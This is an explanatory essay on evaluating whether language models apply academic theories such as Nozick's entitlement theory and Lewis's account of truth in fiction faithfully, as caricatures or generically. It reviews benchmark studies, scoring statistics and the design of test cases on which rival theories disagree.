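# Measuring whether language models apply academic theories faithfully or as caricatures

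## What it means to apply a theory faithfully, and to caricature it

Students, analysts and researchers ask large language models to apply academic theories to particular cases. They might ask a model to judge a tax as a follower of the philosopher John Rawls would, or to read a speech using moral foundations theory, a psychological account of the intuitions behind moral judgement. The reply usually uses the theory's vocabulary, but it may not reach the conclusion a specialist would reach, or may not reach it for the specialist's reasons. A small body of research in computer science, philosophy and political theory tries to measure whether it does both. To measure this, researchers have to start from what the theory implies about a particular case.

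### A farm with a theft in its past

The American philosopher Robert Nozick's entitlement theory, published in 1974, is a good first case because its popular version differs sharply from what he wrote. On this theory, a person's claim to a holding depends on the holding's history. People may come to own unowned things by just acquisition, and may pass them on by just transfer, such as a sale or a gift. If that history involves force or fraud, a third principle, rectification, covers how to correct the injustice.

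Suppose that in 1890 armed men drove a family off its farm and their leader registered the land as his own. His heirs sold it to a buyer who knew nothing of the theft, and the buyer's granddaughter farms it today. The evicted family's descendants are poor, and the government proposes to tax local landowners to pay them. Does the entitlement theory condemn the payment?

One possible answer is that it does not, because the present title rests on a theft. Rectification therefore applies and may require a transfer, and nobody can condemn the payment on Nozick's principles without first working out what rectification requires. Another answer is that the tax is unjust, because the granddaughter's family bought the land on the open market and whatever the market yields is just. A model might also reply that liberty and fairness conflict in this case, and that a modest, well-targeted fund would balance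 the two.

Nozick ends the chapter on distributive justice in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* with a passage that supports the first answer. If all holdings arose properly, distributive justice supplies no argument for a state that does more than protect people's rights. If some did not, the principle of rectification applies. Until someone has worked out what that principle requires of a given society, "one cannot use the analysis and theory presented here to condemn" a scheme of transfer payments, unless rectification clearly could not justify the scheme. Nozick thought that socialism as a punishment for past sins would go too far, but allowed that past injustices might make a more extensive state necessary for a time.

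The faithful answer can still say only that Nozick's theory "may require" the tax, because Nozick never formulated the principle of rectification. Applying it would mean estimating what people would now hold had the injustice not happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* entry calls that task impossible for all practical purposes, because most of the records are missing and a different history would have produced different people. In *Present Payments, Past Wrongs*, the libertarian philosopher Jan Narveson objects on principle. He argues that only the wrongdoer owes rectification, so taxing people who took no part in the theft commits a new injustice, a point Nozick apparently missed. A specialist who agreed with Narveson would reject the tax on the landowners, but not on the grounds that the market outcome is just, since Narveson accepts that the thief wronged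 the family and owed them for it.

### Faithful, exaggerated and generic answers

A framework is a theory whose concepts and rules someone uses to reach conclusions about cases. To apply a framework faithfully is to reach the conclusions that competent specialists in it would reach, for the reasons the framework gives. The expected answer for a test case is the conclusion that specialists say the framework gives. A case is contested when specialists within the same framework disagree about it, as they do over taxing the innocent landowners.

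Specialists can misread a theory too, which is a reason to check their readings against the text. G. A. Cohen, one of Nozick's best-known critics, imagined a rolling pin that rolls downhill into a neighbour's kitchen, where the neighbour mistakes it for one he had lost. Nobody has acted unjustly, so Cohen concluded that Nozick must grant the neighbour ownership. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* entry rejects this reading because a transfer has to be of a kind that confers title, and the absence of wrongdoing is not enough. The entry also concedes that Nozick said little about what does confer title.

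A caricature is an application that stays recognisable but exaggerates the framework's best-known features and drops its qualifications. The idea comes from the study of drawings. *A Definition of Caricature and Caricature and Recognition* (Perkins, 1975) defines a caricature as "a symbol that exaggerates measurements relative to individuating norms". A norm, such as the average nose length, is individuating if some people fall on each side of it. A drawing exaggerates a person's nose if its true length lies between the norm and the length drawn.

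The definition does not require a picture, so it can apply to a theory. Nozick's political theory permits much less redistribution than most, and the market answer about the farm exaggerates this to "none, ever". His true position lies between the norm and the caricature, and readers still recognise the theory because the exaggerated feature does set it apart from most rivals. How a caricature distorts a theory depends on the choice of rivals. Perkins points out that Gulliver would be a giant in one population and a pygmy in another. Nozick spent the first part of the book defending a minimal state against anarchists, so an anarchist's caricature might well present him as a friend of government.

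Exaggeration is harder to detect in a caricatured analysis than in a cartoon, because viewers expect cartoons to exaggerate, while readers of confident prose have no such warning. Perkins also observed that viewers who accept a caricature as a good likeness tend to believe the parts they cannot judge. Similarly, a user who knows only that Nozick defended property rights will see that the market answer agrees, and may then accept its verdict on the farm as well.

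Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, quote Perkins's definition and apply it to language models by comparing simulated answers with the model's default ones. They note that a complete distortion is not a caricature, because its subject is no longer recognisable, and that an answer can be distinctive without being a caricature. This last point also applies to theories. Some of Nozick's actual conclusions are extreme, so an evaluator who marks down every extreme answer will penalise faithful ones.

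Generic drift is the opposite failure, in which the model returns to the answer it would give with no framework named, often while keeping the framework's vocabulary. Perkins's account of portraits offers a parallel here too, since idealised portraits make faces harder to tell apart by pulling them all towards a shared standard of beauty. The advice to balance liberty and fairness is an example of generic drift, because hardly a word would need to change if Rawls's name replaced Nozick's.

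A model can also attribute a rival's theory to the named theorist. In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Biały (2025) asked seven models to apply Rawls and Nozick to an invented world. One small model credited Nozick with the difference principle, which is Rawls's and permits inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. This confusion would be hard to catch in the farm case, because Nozick suggests organising society to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, as a rough rule of thumb for rectifying past injustice. He adds that the example may well be implausible. The recommendation could come from Nozick if it is justified by the claim that the worst-off are the most likely victims of past theft, but without that historical justification it is Rawls's.

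Detecting the mix-up requires a divergent case, one where rival frameworks lead to different conclusions. In Nozick's famous example, a million fans each pay 25 cents, out of money they hold justly, to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. Under the entitlement theory, Chamberlain keeps the $250,000, but under the difference principle, the state should redistribute some of it if that would help the worst-off.

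Finally, a model can recite a theory correctly and then not use it. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tested models on moral dilemmas under various ethical prompts. One prompt was a list of rules from deontology, which judges acts by duties rather than results. The list often included a ban on harming innocents, yet in high-stakes versions of the dilemmas the models decided by consequences. Under this prompt, their decisions conflicted with their own explanations in 14% of cases, compared with less than 6% under the utilitarian and virtue prompts. Asghari and Biały report the opposite case, a model that recalled Nozick's theory poorly but applied it correctly.

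### A theory, its author and its adherents

Users often don't tell a model whose view they want. "What does the entitlement theory imply?", "What would Nozick think?" and "What would libertarians say?" have different correct answers and require different evidence, even though they sound interchangeable.

The 1974 text and the specialists who interpret it determine what the theory implies. Nozick's own views changed over time. He was a socialist as an undergraduate, seemed to repudiate parts of the doctrine in a 1989 book, and in a 2001 interview called the rumours of his apostasy "much exaggerated". A survey could establish what libertarians would say, but if most of them opposed the payment to the evicted family's descendants, a model that predicted this would be right about libertarians and could still be wrong about the theory.

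Much of the research on caricature in language models concerns simulated groups of people. When Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as a nonbinary person on the topic of computers and electronics, the replies focused on identity and activism instead of the topic. The problem there is that a varied group was reduced to one type. A model caricatures a theory by dropping its qualifications, so findings about simulated groups suggest what to look for when models apply theories, but don't show how often it occurs.

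### Why a fluent summary is weak evidence

Teachers treat a good definition as a sign of understanding, and with people they are usually right. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of regular ways, so a few well-chosen questions can expose a mistake. For example, someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define and write one incorrectly. The paper uses the term "keystone" for a set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if they interpret the concept correctly in every case. The same test may not work for a model, because its misunderstandings may differ from human ones.

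The study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. On yes-or-no classification, they got a little over a quarter of the questions wrong, which is a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 equals guessing.

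Stronger models have since replaced those tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a single concept such as the sunk cost fallacy is much simpler than a theory of justice. Newer evidence suggests that the size of the gap varies by benchmark. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared how well models identify what a character knows or believes with how well they use that knowledge to predict and judge behaviour. On one benchmark the difference ranged from 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points, with the largest from a Llama model that scored 99.4% on identifying and 27.5% on using the knowledge. On another benchmark the difference was at most 8.5 points, and changes to the procedure recovered part of the loss.

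A model's correct list of Nozick's three principles doesn't show whether it will apply the third one to the farm case. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures, because a test of summaries measures only how well the model summarises.

### How a prompt steers a model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The text begins with the prompt, so changing the prompt changes which continuations are probable. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe how developers train the model further until its replies read like those of a particular character, a helpful assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is.

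On this view, Nozick's name makes a model more likely to write the kind of thing people write about him, which includes a good deal of caricature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many of his supporters and critics have argued as though his theory could be used to judge present-day distributions, although Nozick said it could not. A model could learn this exaggeration from their writing.

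The assistant character may have the opposite effect and make a model's answers more generic. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activity of three open models when they played 275 roles with their activity as the default character. The generalist was among the roles closest to the default in all three models. "Moderate" was among the closest traits in one model and "diplomatic" in another, while the zealot was among the most distant roles in two. A moderate, diplomatic generalist would probably write something like the liberty-and-fairness answer. The paper did not test academic theories, so this is only a possible cause of generic drift.

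Evaluators can look for drift by varying the prompt. A plain prompt sets the task without naming or explaining the framework, such as "Should the government make this payment?" A theory prompt names the framework, states its principles, or both. Giving the model a role ("you are a Nozick scholar") is a looser instruction. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends roles for guiding style, tone and how the model interprets the task. Style and tone can change without changing the conclusion.

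Even when a prompt explicitly tells models which theory to use, they do better with some theories than with others. *MoReBench* (2025) graded models with rubrics, which are lists of separately graded criteria, usually weighted, that a good answer should meet or avoid. Average scores were 65.9% for Kantian ethics and 64.8% for Bentham's utilitarianism, but 58.0% for Aristotelian virtue ethics and 56.7% for David Gauthier's contractarianism, which derives morality from bargains between self-interested people. Some of the difference may come from harder rubrics for the lower-scoring theories.

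### Two statistics for comparing judgements

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two Nozick specialists each sort 100 model answers into faithful and unfaithful. They agree on 80 answers, calling 45 faithful and 35 unfaithful. One specialist calls 50 answers faithful in total, and the other calls 60 faithful. Raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree half the time (0.5 × 0.6 plus 0.5 × 0.4). Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most that was possible above chance, which here is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is chance level. The correction matters most when nearly all answers get the same label. If each specialist called 90 of the 100 answers faithful, chance would produce 82 agreements, so 84 agreements would give a kappa of only 0.11.

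F1 measures how well a judge finds one kind of answer among many. It runs from 0 to 1, and both missed cases and false alarms lower it. Suppose the specialists identify 20 caricatures among the 100 answers. A model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's answers, flags 25 answers, and 15 of those flags are correct. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 15/25 = 0.60. Its recall, the share of the caricatures it caught, is 15/20 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67. A judge that never flagged anything would label 80 of the 100 answers correctly, but its F1 would be 0.

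## Turning a theory into rules with expected answers

An evaluator needs an answer key to score a model's answers. Academic theories do not come with one, so someone has to derive the expected answers from the theorist's text. That involves choices a specialist might dispute, and a bad choice can make a faithful model look wrong.

### From a text to an answer key

The work divides into six steps, illustrated here with Nozick and the stolen farm.

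1. Choose a version of the theory. Theorists revise their views, so the evaluator names a text and a date, such as the entitlement theory of 1974.
2. Extract the core assumptions, the claims that the theory could not drop without becoming a different theory. One of Nozick's is that the justice of a holding depends on its history.
3. Write conditional rules that lead from features of a case to a conclusion. For example, if a holding's history includes a theft, and nobody has worked out what rectification requires, then the theory gives no grounds for condemning a transfer payment, unless rectification clearly could not justify it.
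4. Build items, which are cases that the rules decide. A second farm, identical except that every owner bought it honestly, would test whether the model notices the theft.
5. Have specialists label the items independently, and measure how often they agree.
6. Give the items to the model with a plain prompt and with a theory prompt, and compare the scores.

Pichler and Pagel (2026), in *Evaluating Humanities Theory Alignment in Large Language Models*, applied most of this procedure to three theories. They point out that theories in the humanities are often not explicit, ordered and consistent systems, so an evaluator usually has to reconstruct a theory before testing it. They also accept that a reconstruction can narrow the original concept. One of the theories, David Lewis's account of truth in fiction, shows how important the first step is.

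### A snake on a bell rope

Lewis, an American philosopher, wanted to explain what makes a sentence true in a story. Arthur Conan Doyle did not need to write that Sherlock Holmes has two nostrils for readers to take it as true. In *Truth in fiction* (Lewis, 1978), the explanation uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. The relevant worlds are those where somebody tells the same story as known fact instead of fiction. Lewis offered three analyses of which sentences are then true in the story:

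- On the explicit analysis, a sentence is true in the story if it is true in every one of those worlds.
- On the reality analysis, it is true in the story if some such world where it holds differs less from the actual world, on balance, than any where it does not.
- On the belief analysis, the comparison is with the world as the author's community generally believed it to be.

The three can give different answers about whether Holmes is wrong, in the story, in "The Adventure of the Speckled Band". Holmes concludes that a snake killed the victim after climbing a bell rope. In a 1970 *Scientific American* passage that Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) reprints, Carl Gans took the snake to be a Russell's viper. He objected that this species cannot climb ropes, so either the snake reached the victim some other way or "the case remains open".

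Lewis noted that Doyle never quite says that Holmes was right. The snake therefore climbed the rope in only some of the worlds where somebody tells the story as known fact, so the explicit analysis does not settle whether it did.

On the reality analysis, Holmes was wrong that the viper climbed the rope. A world with ordinary vipers and a mistaken detective is more like the actual world than one where vipers climb ropes and the detective is right. Holmes's reputation for being right doesn't change this, because the actual world has no Holmes for the story to resemble.

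Under the belief analysis, the answer depends on what Doyle's first readers believed. If they generally believed that such snakes could climb ropes, Holmes was right. If they shared no belief about it, the analysis doesn't settle the question.

| Analysis | "The snake climbed the rope" | "Holmes was wrong about the rope" |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Open | Open |
| Reality | False | True |
| Belief, if readers thought such snakes climb | True | False |
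| Belief, if readers had no shared view | Open | Open |

Doyle calls the animal a swamp adder. A reader who takes the swamp adder to be an invented species can let it climb without changing the facts about any real snake. The expected answer therefore also depends on whether the species is invented, a premise that Lewis's theory does not supply.

García-Carpintero writes in *Truth in Fiction Reprised* that Lewis avoided committing himself to any of the analyses and thought that each captured how some people talk about fiction. The explicit analysis suits people who object to reading anything into a story that is not explicitly there, though García-Carpintero thinks it yields too few truths for ordinary purposes. The question of what "Lewis's theory" implies about the snake therefore has no single answer unless the evaluator specifies which analysis to apply.

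The expected answer can also depend on the date of the text a rule comes from. Doyle places Watson's war wound in the shoulder in one passage and in the leg in another. In 1978 Lewis suggested dividing an inconsistent story into consistent versions and counting as true only what holds in all of them. It is then true that Watson was wounded, but no statement placing the wound in the shoulder or in the leg specifically is true. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, came to prefer counting as true whatever holds in at least one version. Either placement is then true, but it is not true that the wound was in both places. "Watson was wounded in the shoulder" would therefore change from untrue to true between the two texts, although Lewis added that one could keep both methods as two senses of truth in fiction.

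### Three theories in German

Pichler and Pagel tested Lewis's three analyses separately, calling them Principles 1, 2 and 3. They also covered the theorists Donald Davidson and Wolfgang Iser.

Davidson, an American philosopher of language, proposed that a listener could understand a speaker of an unknown language by knowing a theory of the conditions under which the speaker's sentences are true. The listener develops this theory by charity, choosing interpretations that make the speaker coherent and mostly right. Pichler and Pagel turned this into a task about ten short newspaper articles. A sentence is true if the situation described in the article entails it, and false if the situation entails its negation. They left out sentences whose truth can't be determined from the article. For example, an item that gives a man's age as 42 is true, and one that gives it as 52 is false.

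Iser, a German literary theorist, held that readers complete a text by filling its gaps (*Leerstellen*). Pichler and Pagel define a gap as a missing relation between things the text states, which prompts the reader to make sense of the connection. In their example, Arthur Schnitzler's *Amerika*, a man arriving in America remembers Anna, a lover he has lost touch with. It is true that Anna has curly hair and false that she has straight hair. Whether she left him is a gap, because Schnitzler describes the happy past and the lonely present without saying how one led to the other.

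The Lewis and Iser items used *Amerika* and Wolfgang Borchert's story *Das Brot*, and all the items were in German. For Davidson and Lewis, one of the two authors wrote the sentences and the other labelled them. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.709 to 0.971, and the authors kept only the items they agreed on. They wrote the Iser items together, so those have no kappa.

These kappas show that the two authors, who had both worked on the rules, could apply them in much the same way. An outside Lewis scholar might still reject the labels, since both authors could share a misreading. Dropping the disagreements also removed the sentences most likely to be contested.

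The researchers gave each model the full text and one sentence at a time, using three kinds of prompt. The plain prompt cast the model as a literary scholar and asked for a label. The theory prompt added the relevant principle, often in logical notation. The sentence-completion prompt gave the text and an unfinished statement about the sentence, with a blank for the label. The researchers ran each combination two or three times on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen 3 Next, Mistral's Ministral 14B, and a Gemini Flash model. The Gemini Flash version is unclear, because the methods section lists 2.0 and the results section lists 3.

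Gemini had the best score in all nine experiments. The scores below are weighted F1, which averages the F1 of each label in proportion to how often it occurs. The last column gives the score for always choosing the most common label.

| Test | Items | Kappa | Best F1 | Prompt that produced it | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 170 | 0.709 | 0.953 | Theory | 0.373 |
| Lewis explicit, Schnitzler | 74 | 0.850 | 1.000 | Theory | 0.379 |
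| Lewis reality, Schnitzler | 71 | 0.774 | 0.916 | Plain | 0.423 |
| Lewis belief, Schnitzler | 73 | 0.822 | 0.905 | Theory | 0.437 |
| Lewis explicit, Borchert | 69 | 0.971 | 0.986 | Plain | 0.408 |
| Lewis reality, Borchert | 69 | 0.971 | 0.841 | Plain | 0.425 |
| Lewis belief, Borchert | 68 | 0.941 | 0.868 | Plain | 0.436 |
| Iser, Schnitzler | 60 | none | 0.752 | Theory | 0.176 |
| Iser, Borchert | 60 | none | 0.783 | Theory | 0.176 |

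### Did stating the theory help?

The theory prompt seemed to lower performance on average. Across the four models, mean F1 on Lewis was 0.16 higher with the plain prompt than with the theory prompt (0.822 against 0.674 for Schnitzler, and 0.828 against 0.656 for Borchert). On Iser, it was higher with the plain prompt by 0.25 for Schnitzler and 0.20 for Borchert. Earlier studies of focalization, the perspective from which a story is told, had also found models unresponsive to theoretical instructions.

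Pichler and Pagel write in their abstract that theory prompts help on the Davidson task, but their mean score was lower with the theory prompt (0.778) than with the plain one (0.833). The claim holds only for the highest single score, Gemini's 0.953. They also conclude that plain prompts do better "across all tasks and models", yet Gemini's best score came from a theory prompt in five of the nine experiments.

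The sentence-completion prompt averaged 0.373 on Davidson, the same score a model would get by always choosing the most common label. Pichler and Pagel attribute this to the models' training, because models trained to follow instructions no longer simply continue a text. The prompt also never lists the permitted labels. The low score is therefore weak evidence of whether the models had learned any of the theories.

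The researchers used McNemar's test to check whether differences between prompts on the Davidson and Lewis items were significant. The test compares two prompts and ignores sentences that both get right or both get wrong. If one prompt alone is right on *b* sentences and the other alone on *c*, the statistic is (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If only one of the two prompts is right on ten of 69 sentences, a nine-to-one split gives 6.4, which is significant, but an eight-to-two split gives 3.6, which is not, even though the better prompt's accuracy is almost 9 percentage points higher. For Iser, they used Cochran's Q, which extends the test to check whether success rates differ among several prompts.

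Pichler and Pagel report that only 17% of the comparisons between theory and plain prompts were significant, but their table and text together imply 8%. The table lists 108 comparisons (three pairs of prompts for each of four models in nine experiments), of which 75 were significant. According to the text, all 72 comparisons involving the sentence-completion prompt were significant, which leaves three of the 36 between theory and plain prompts. Chance alone would produce about two significant results in 36 tests at the 5% level.

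For most models on most tasks, the study did not detect a difference between stating the theory and leaving it out. Each Lewis or Iser test had only 60 to 74 sentences, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The two prompts also differed in more than the theory. The Lewis theory prompts told the models to read "and", "or" and "if...then" in the strict logical sense, and to ignore rhetorical, poetic or emotional aspects unless they affected truth. Those instructions could have caused a change in score, so a cleaner comparison would include them in both prompts.

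### Scores of zero

The average gap is so large, even though so few comparisons are significant, most likely because a few models scored very poorly with the theory prompts. For Iser's theory, Pichler and Pagel also report macro F1, which gives each label equal weight. With the theory prompt, Claude scored at most 0.02 on Schnitzler and 0.00 on Borchert, compared with 0.41 and 0.37 with the plain prompt. Mistral's model scored 0.13 and 0.00 with the theory prompt. Gemini improved with the theory prompt, from 0.54 to 0.75 on Schnitzler and from 0.64 to 0.78 on Borchert.

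A model that gave all 60 sentences the same label would score about 0.18. To score zero, it would have to get every sentence wrong or, as seems much more probable, answer in a form that the scoring program could not read. A model that wrote a paragraph of analysis before a correct label might still score zero. Pichler and Pagel also give the third label three different names in the paper ("not articulated", "not fully articulated" and "not formulated"). Such inconsistency can cause errors in automatic scoring, though it would not make correct answers of "true" or "false" count as wrong.

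The appendix includes the Lewis prompts but not the Iser ones, so readers cannot settle this from the paper alone. The researchers have also published their notebooks and result tables, which might contain the answer.

They read Claude's results as a sign that it handles formal theory poorly. Notation is unlikely to be the cause, because when they replaced the logical symbols in the Davidson prompt with ordinary words in one of their own experiments, Claude's score fell from 0.507 to 0.386 and Mistral's from 0.822 to 0.763, while Gemini's barely changed.

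The collapses also affect the Lewis average. Claude failed completely on the theory prompt for the explicit analysis of Schnitzler, the same test on which Gemini was perfect. If one model of four falls from 0.8 to zero, the average drops by 0.20, which is more than the 0.16 gap. Until somebody separates unreadable answers from wrong ones, that gap is poor evidence that explaining a theory makes models worse at applying it.

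The Borchert scores are more informative, because Gemini's best results there all came from the plain prompt. Its score of 0.986 on the explicit analysis amounts to about one error in 69 sentences, compared with about eleven on the reality analysis and nine on the belief analysis. The plain prompt doesn't specify the analysis, so Gemini presumably gave nearly the same answers each time, and most of the extra errors must come from sentences whose label changes with the analysis. There seem to be only about ten of these, and a model can match Lewis's expected answers on the rest by reading carefully, whether or not it knows the theory. The result suggests that Gemini's default reading of this story is close to the explicit analysis, and that stating either of the other two did not raise its score.

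### Is the reconstruction itself a caricature?

In their main text, Pichler and Pagel summarise Lewis's reality analysis as the principle that whatever corresponds to the real world is also true in the fiction. Taken literally, this would make it true in the Holmes stories that no such detective ever lived in Baker Street. Lewis lets in real-world facts only so far as the story allows, and the summary caricatures his analysis by dropping that limit. The versions in the prompts are much better because they follow Lewis's wording closely.

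Calling the three analyses "principles" is also misleading, because principles normally work together. Lewis weighed these as rival accounts, and they can contradict one another about a single sentence. Pichler and Pagel score each one separately, so the contradictions don't cause a practical problem.

A more serious difficulty is that some of their labels may misapply Lewis's theory. One Schnitzler item reads "The Emperor of Austria-Hungary is named Franz Joseph". They label it false on the reality analysis, which they judge by what is valid knowledge today, and true on the belief analysis, which they judge by what was valid knowledge when the story appeared. Austria-Hungary has no emperor today, but the actual world that Lewis compares with a story includes the past, and Franz Joseph was emperor when Schnitzler wrote *Amerika*. If the story is set at about that time, the worlds that differ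 least from ours are ones where he reigns. A Lewis specialist would therefore probably label the sentence true on both analyses, and a model that reasoned as Lewis did would lose a mark on the reality analysis.

Critics of the reality analysis have complained that it counts too much history as true in a story. García-Carpintero reports a dispute over whether it makes facts about the 2016 American election true in the Holmes stories, which one philosopher finds absurd and another accepts. An analysis open to this complaint would be unlikely to exclude the emperor of the author's own country.

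The two-way labels distort Lewis as well. Under Pichler and Pagel's rule for the explicit analysis, any sentence that does not hold in every relevant world is false, so "The snake climbed the rope" and "The snake did not climb the rope" would both be false. Lewis allowed for questions that a story doesn't settle, such as the blood type of Inspector Lestrade in the Holmes stories. A third label would have fixed this, and Pichler and Pagel already had one for Iser.

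With Davidson the problem is closer to generic drift. Checking a sentence against a newspaper article is ordinary reading comprehension, and it is hard to think of a rival theory of meaning that would give the man a different age. The test leaves out the distinctive part of Davidson's work, in which a listener builds up an interpretation of an unknown language from a speaker's behaviour. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model reads carefully, but almost no evidence that it can apply Davidson's theory. Pichler and Pagel acknowledge that language models lack beliefs and that the test lacks the real-world setting Davidson's account assumes.

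The Iser rule keeps more of its theory because it requires a missing connection that the reader has to supply. But a text also leaves out many details without creating a gap in Iser's sense. For example, Schnitzler doesn't give Anna's shoe size, and readers don't need it to follow the story. None of the three labels clearly fits a sentence about her shoe size, so an evaluator would need a fourth label or a rule for excluding such items.

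### Writing the choices down

An outside specialist can object to decisions like these only if the evaluator has recorded them. Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues (2026) propose a short form for recording them in *Theory Trace Card*. They designed it for tests of social abilities such as empathy and moral reasoning, where they think researchers often measure one part of an ability and claim to have measured all of it. The form has four fields: the theory and its components, the components that the test exercises, the task and its scoring, and the conclusions that the scores can support.

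One of their examples uses moral foundations theory. The card lists five foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) and states that the test covers only fairness. Under limitations, it adds that fairness in this theory combines equality with proportionality, so the results are informative only where the distinction between the two does not matter. The test measures agreement with human responses, but testing whether a model can apply the theory would require labels from specialists.

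Pichler and Pagel did not publish a card. One for their test of the reality analysis on *Amerika* might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Theory | Lewis's reality analysis of 1978, one of three that he offered; "actual world" means what is valid knowledge today |
| Components exercised | Which real-world facts carry over into a story; no inconsistent stories |
| Task and scoring | 71 German sentences about one story; answers "true" or "false"; weighted F1 against labels on which both authors agreed |
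| Inference and limitations | Supports claims about this analysis and this story only; "false" includes questions the story leaves open; no outside Lewis specialist checked the labels |

The form also requires evaluators to justify each step from a score to a broader claim. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues take this idea from the psychometrician Michael Kane, who distinguished three inferences: from answers to a score, from that score to similar tasks, and from those tasks to behaviour outside the test. For *Amerika*, even the second inference is weak, because the same model under the same plain prompt scored 0.916 on the reality analysis of Schnitzler and 0.841 on that of Borchert.

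Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues give worked examples but don't test whether cards change how people interpret results. They accept that two people may fill in the same card differently, and they consider the disagreement informative. Writing a card for an existing benchmark also involves some guesswork. For one empathy benchmark, they had to assign the nearest psychological theory themselves, because its makers had used a looser notion of empathy. Nor does filling in a card guarantee that its contents are correct. A card would not have fixed the Franz Joseph label, but a Lewis scholar who read "what is valid knowledge today" in the first field could have objected before anyone tested a model on the sentence.

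## Choosing cases on which rival theories disagree

A test can have a correct answer key and still not show which theory a model applied. Lewis's three analyses seem to agree about most of the sentences on Borchert's story, so a model could judge those sentences correctly while applying the wrong analysis. Most frameworks have this problem because philosophers tend to abandon theories that get too many ordinary cases wrong, and the remaining theories mostly agree with common sense and therefore with each other.

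Suppose a framework and ordinary judgement give the same answer to 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A model that ignores the framework and relies on good ordinary judgement scores 80% overall and 0% on the 20 cases where the answers differ. Only those 20 cases show whether a model used the framework. A model that applies the framework to half of them scores 90% overall, which is 10 points higher than the first model on the whole test and 50 points higher on those 20 cases.

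*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked models how they would have voted in 1,749 US Supreme Court cases, then compared their votes with those of justices appointed by Democrats and by Republicans. Most models agreed with the two groups at similar rates, partly because many of the decisions were unanimous or nearly so. In a unanimous case, a model that agrees with one group must also agree with the other, so its vote doesn't show which side it favours.

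### A table of cases and answers

An evaluator can find useful cases by listing candidates in a table with a column for each kind of answer. Specialists fill in the faithful column. The evaluator fills in the caricature column by applying the theory's best-known rule without its qualifications, which for Nozick might be "whatever the market yields is just". The generic column should come from running the plain prompt several times, since a guess about the model's usual answer may be wrong. The generic answers below are only plausible ones.

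| Question | Entitlement theory | Caricature | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief still has the tractor he stole last week. Must he return it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every owner of a farm acquired it honestly. Is it unjust to tax the present owner to support poor families nearby? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Armed men stole the farm in 1890. Is it unjust to tax the present owner to pay the victims' descendants? | Not on present knowledge | Yes | No |

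The tractor tests nothing and can go. The honest farm separates Nozick's theory from the generic answer but not from the caricature. The stolen farm does the reverse if the evaluator records only whether the model condemned the tax. Neither farm is enough alone, but a model that condemns the first tax and not the second has matched the theory, while one that condemns both has matched the caricature and one that condemns neither has probably drifted. (Narveson's objection makes the stolen farm a contested case, which complicates the scoring.)

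Each rival framework needs its own column. Rawls's difference principle would probably permit both taxes if they helped the worst-off, as the generic answer does, so the two farm cases can't distinguish a model that has drifted toward the generic answer from one that has confused Nozick with Rawls. Distinguishing them requires a case where Rawls departs from ordinary judgement. One candidate is a reform that makes nearly everyone much richer and the poorest slightly poorer. The difference principle rejects it, but a model given the plain prompt might not.

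Discarding rows makes the estimate of a model's accuracy less precise. If a model gets 10 of 20 divergent cases right, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 27% to 73%, so evaluators usually need to write more divergent cases as well as filter the ones they have. The easiest way to find disagreement with common sense is to collect a theory's most extreme conclusions, but a model that caricatures the theory would do well on a test made only of those. Including cases like the stolen farm, where the theory is milder than its reputation, corrects for this.

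### Rawls and Nozick in a world of shapes

Asghari and Biały wanted a case no model could have read about, so they invented a world containing only sentient two-dimensional shapes. The fewer angles a shape has, the more easily it can join the Highest Council, and shapes have no influence over how many angles they get. They asked models how to ensure, according to Rawls or according to Nozick, that this world is just. Web searches for either philosopher together with geometric shapes found nothing relevant.

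The question would be a poor test of a model that had not been trained on the two philosophers' work, so the researchers first checked familiarity using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction, and 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. The opening of the US Declaration of Independence scored at most 1.5, and a random quotation from a colleague scored at least 140. A famous passage from Rawls scored between 2.3 and 4.0, and one from Nozick between 3.2 and 13.9. Their less famous passages scored between 20 and 46.

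These figures make it likely that the models had trained on at least some text by or about both men. They are weaker evidence for the suggestion that most of the models knew Rawls slightly better, because all four models checked predicted the less famous Nozick passage better than the less famous Rawls one. Technical problems prevented the check on three of the seven models, including the one that later did best.

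The two researchers then graded the answers as they would student essays, for recalling the theory, applying it to the shapes, and reflecting on the answer. The models were current in December 2024.

| Model | Rawls: recall | Rawls: application | Nozick: recall | Nozick: application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 2 27B | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Yes | No | No |
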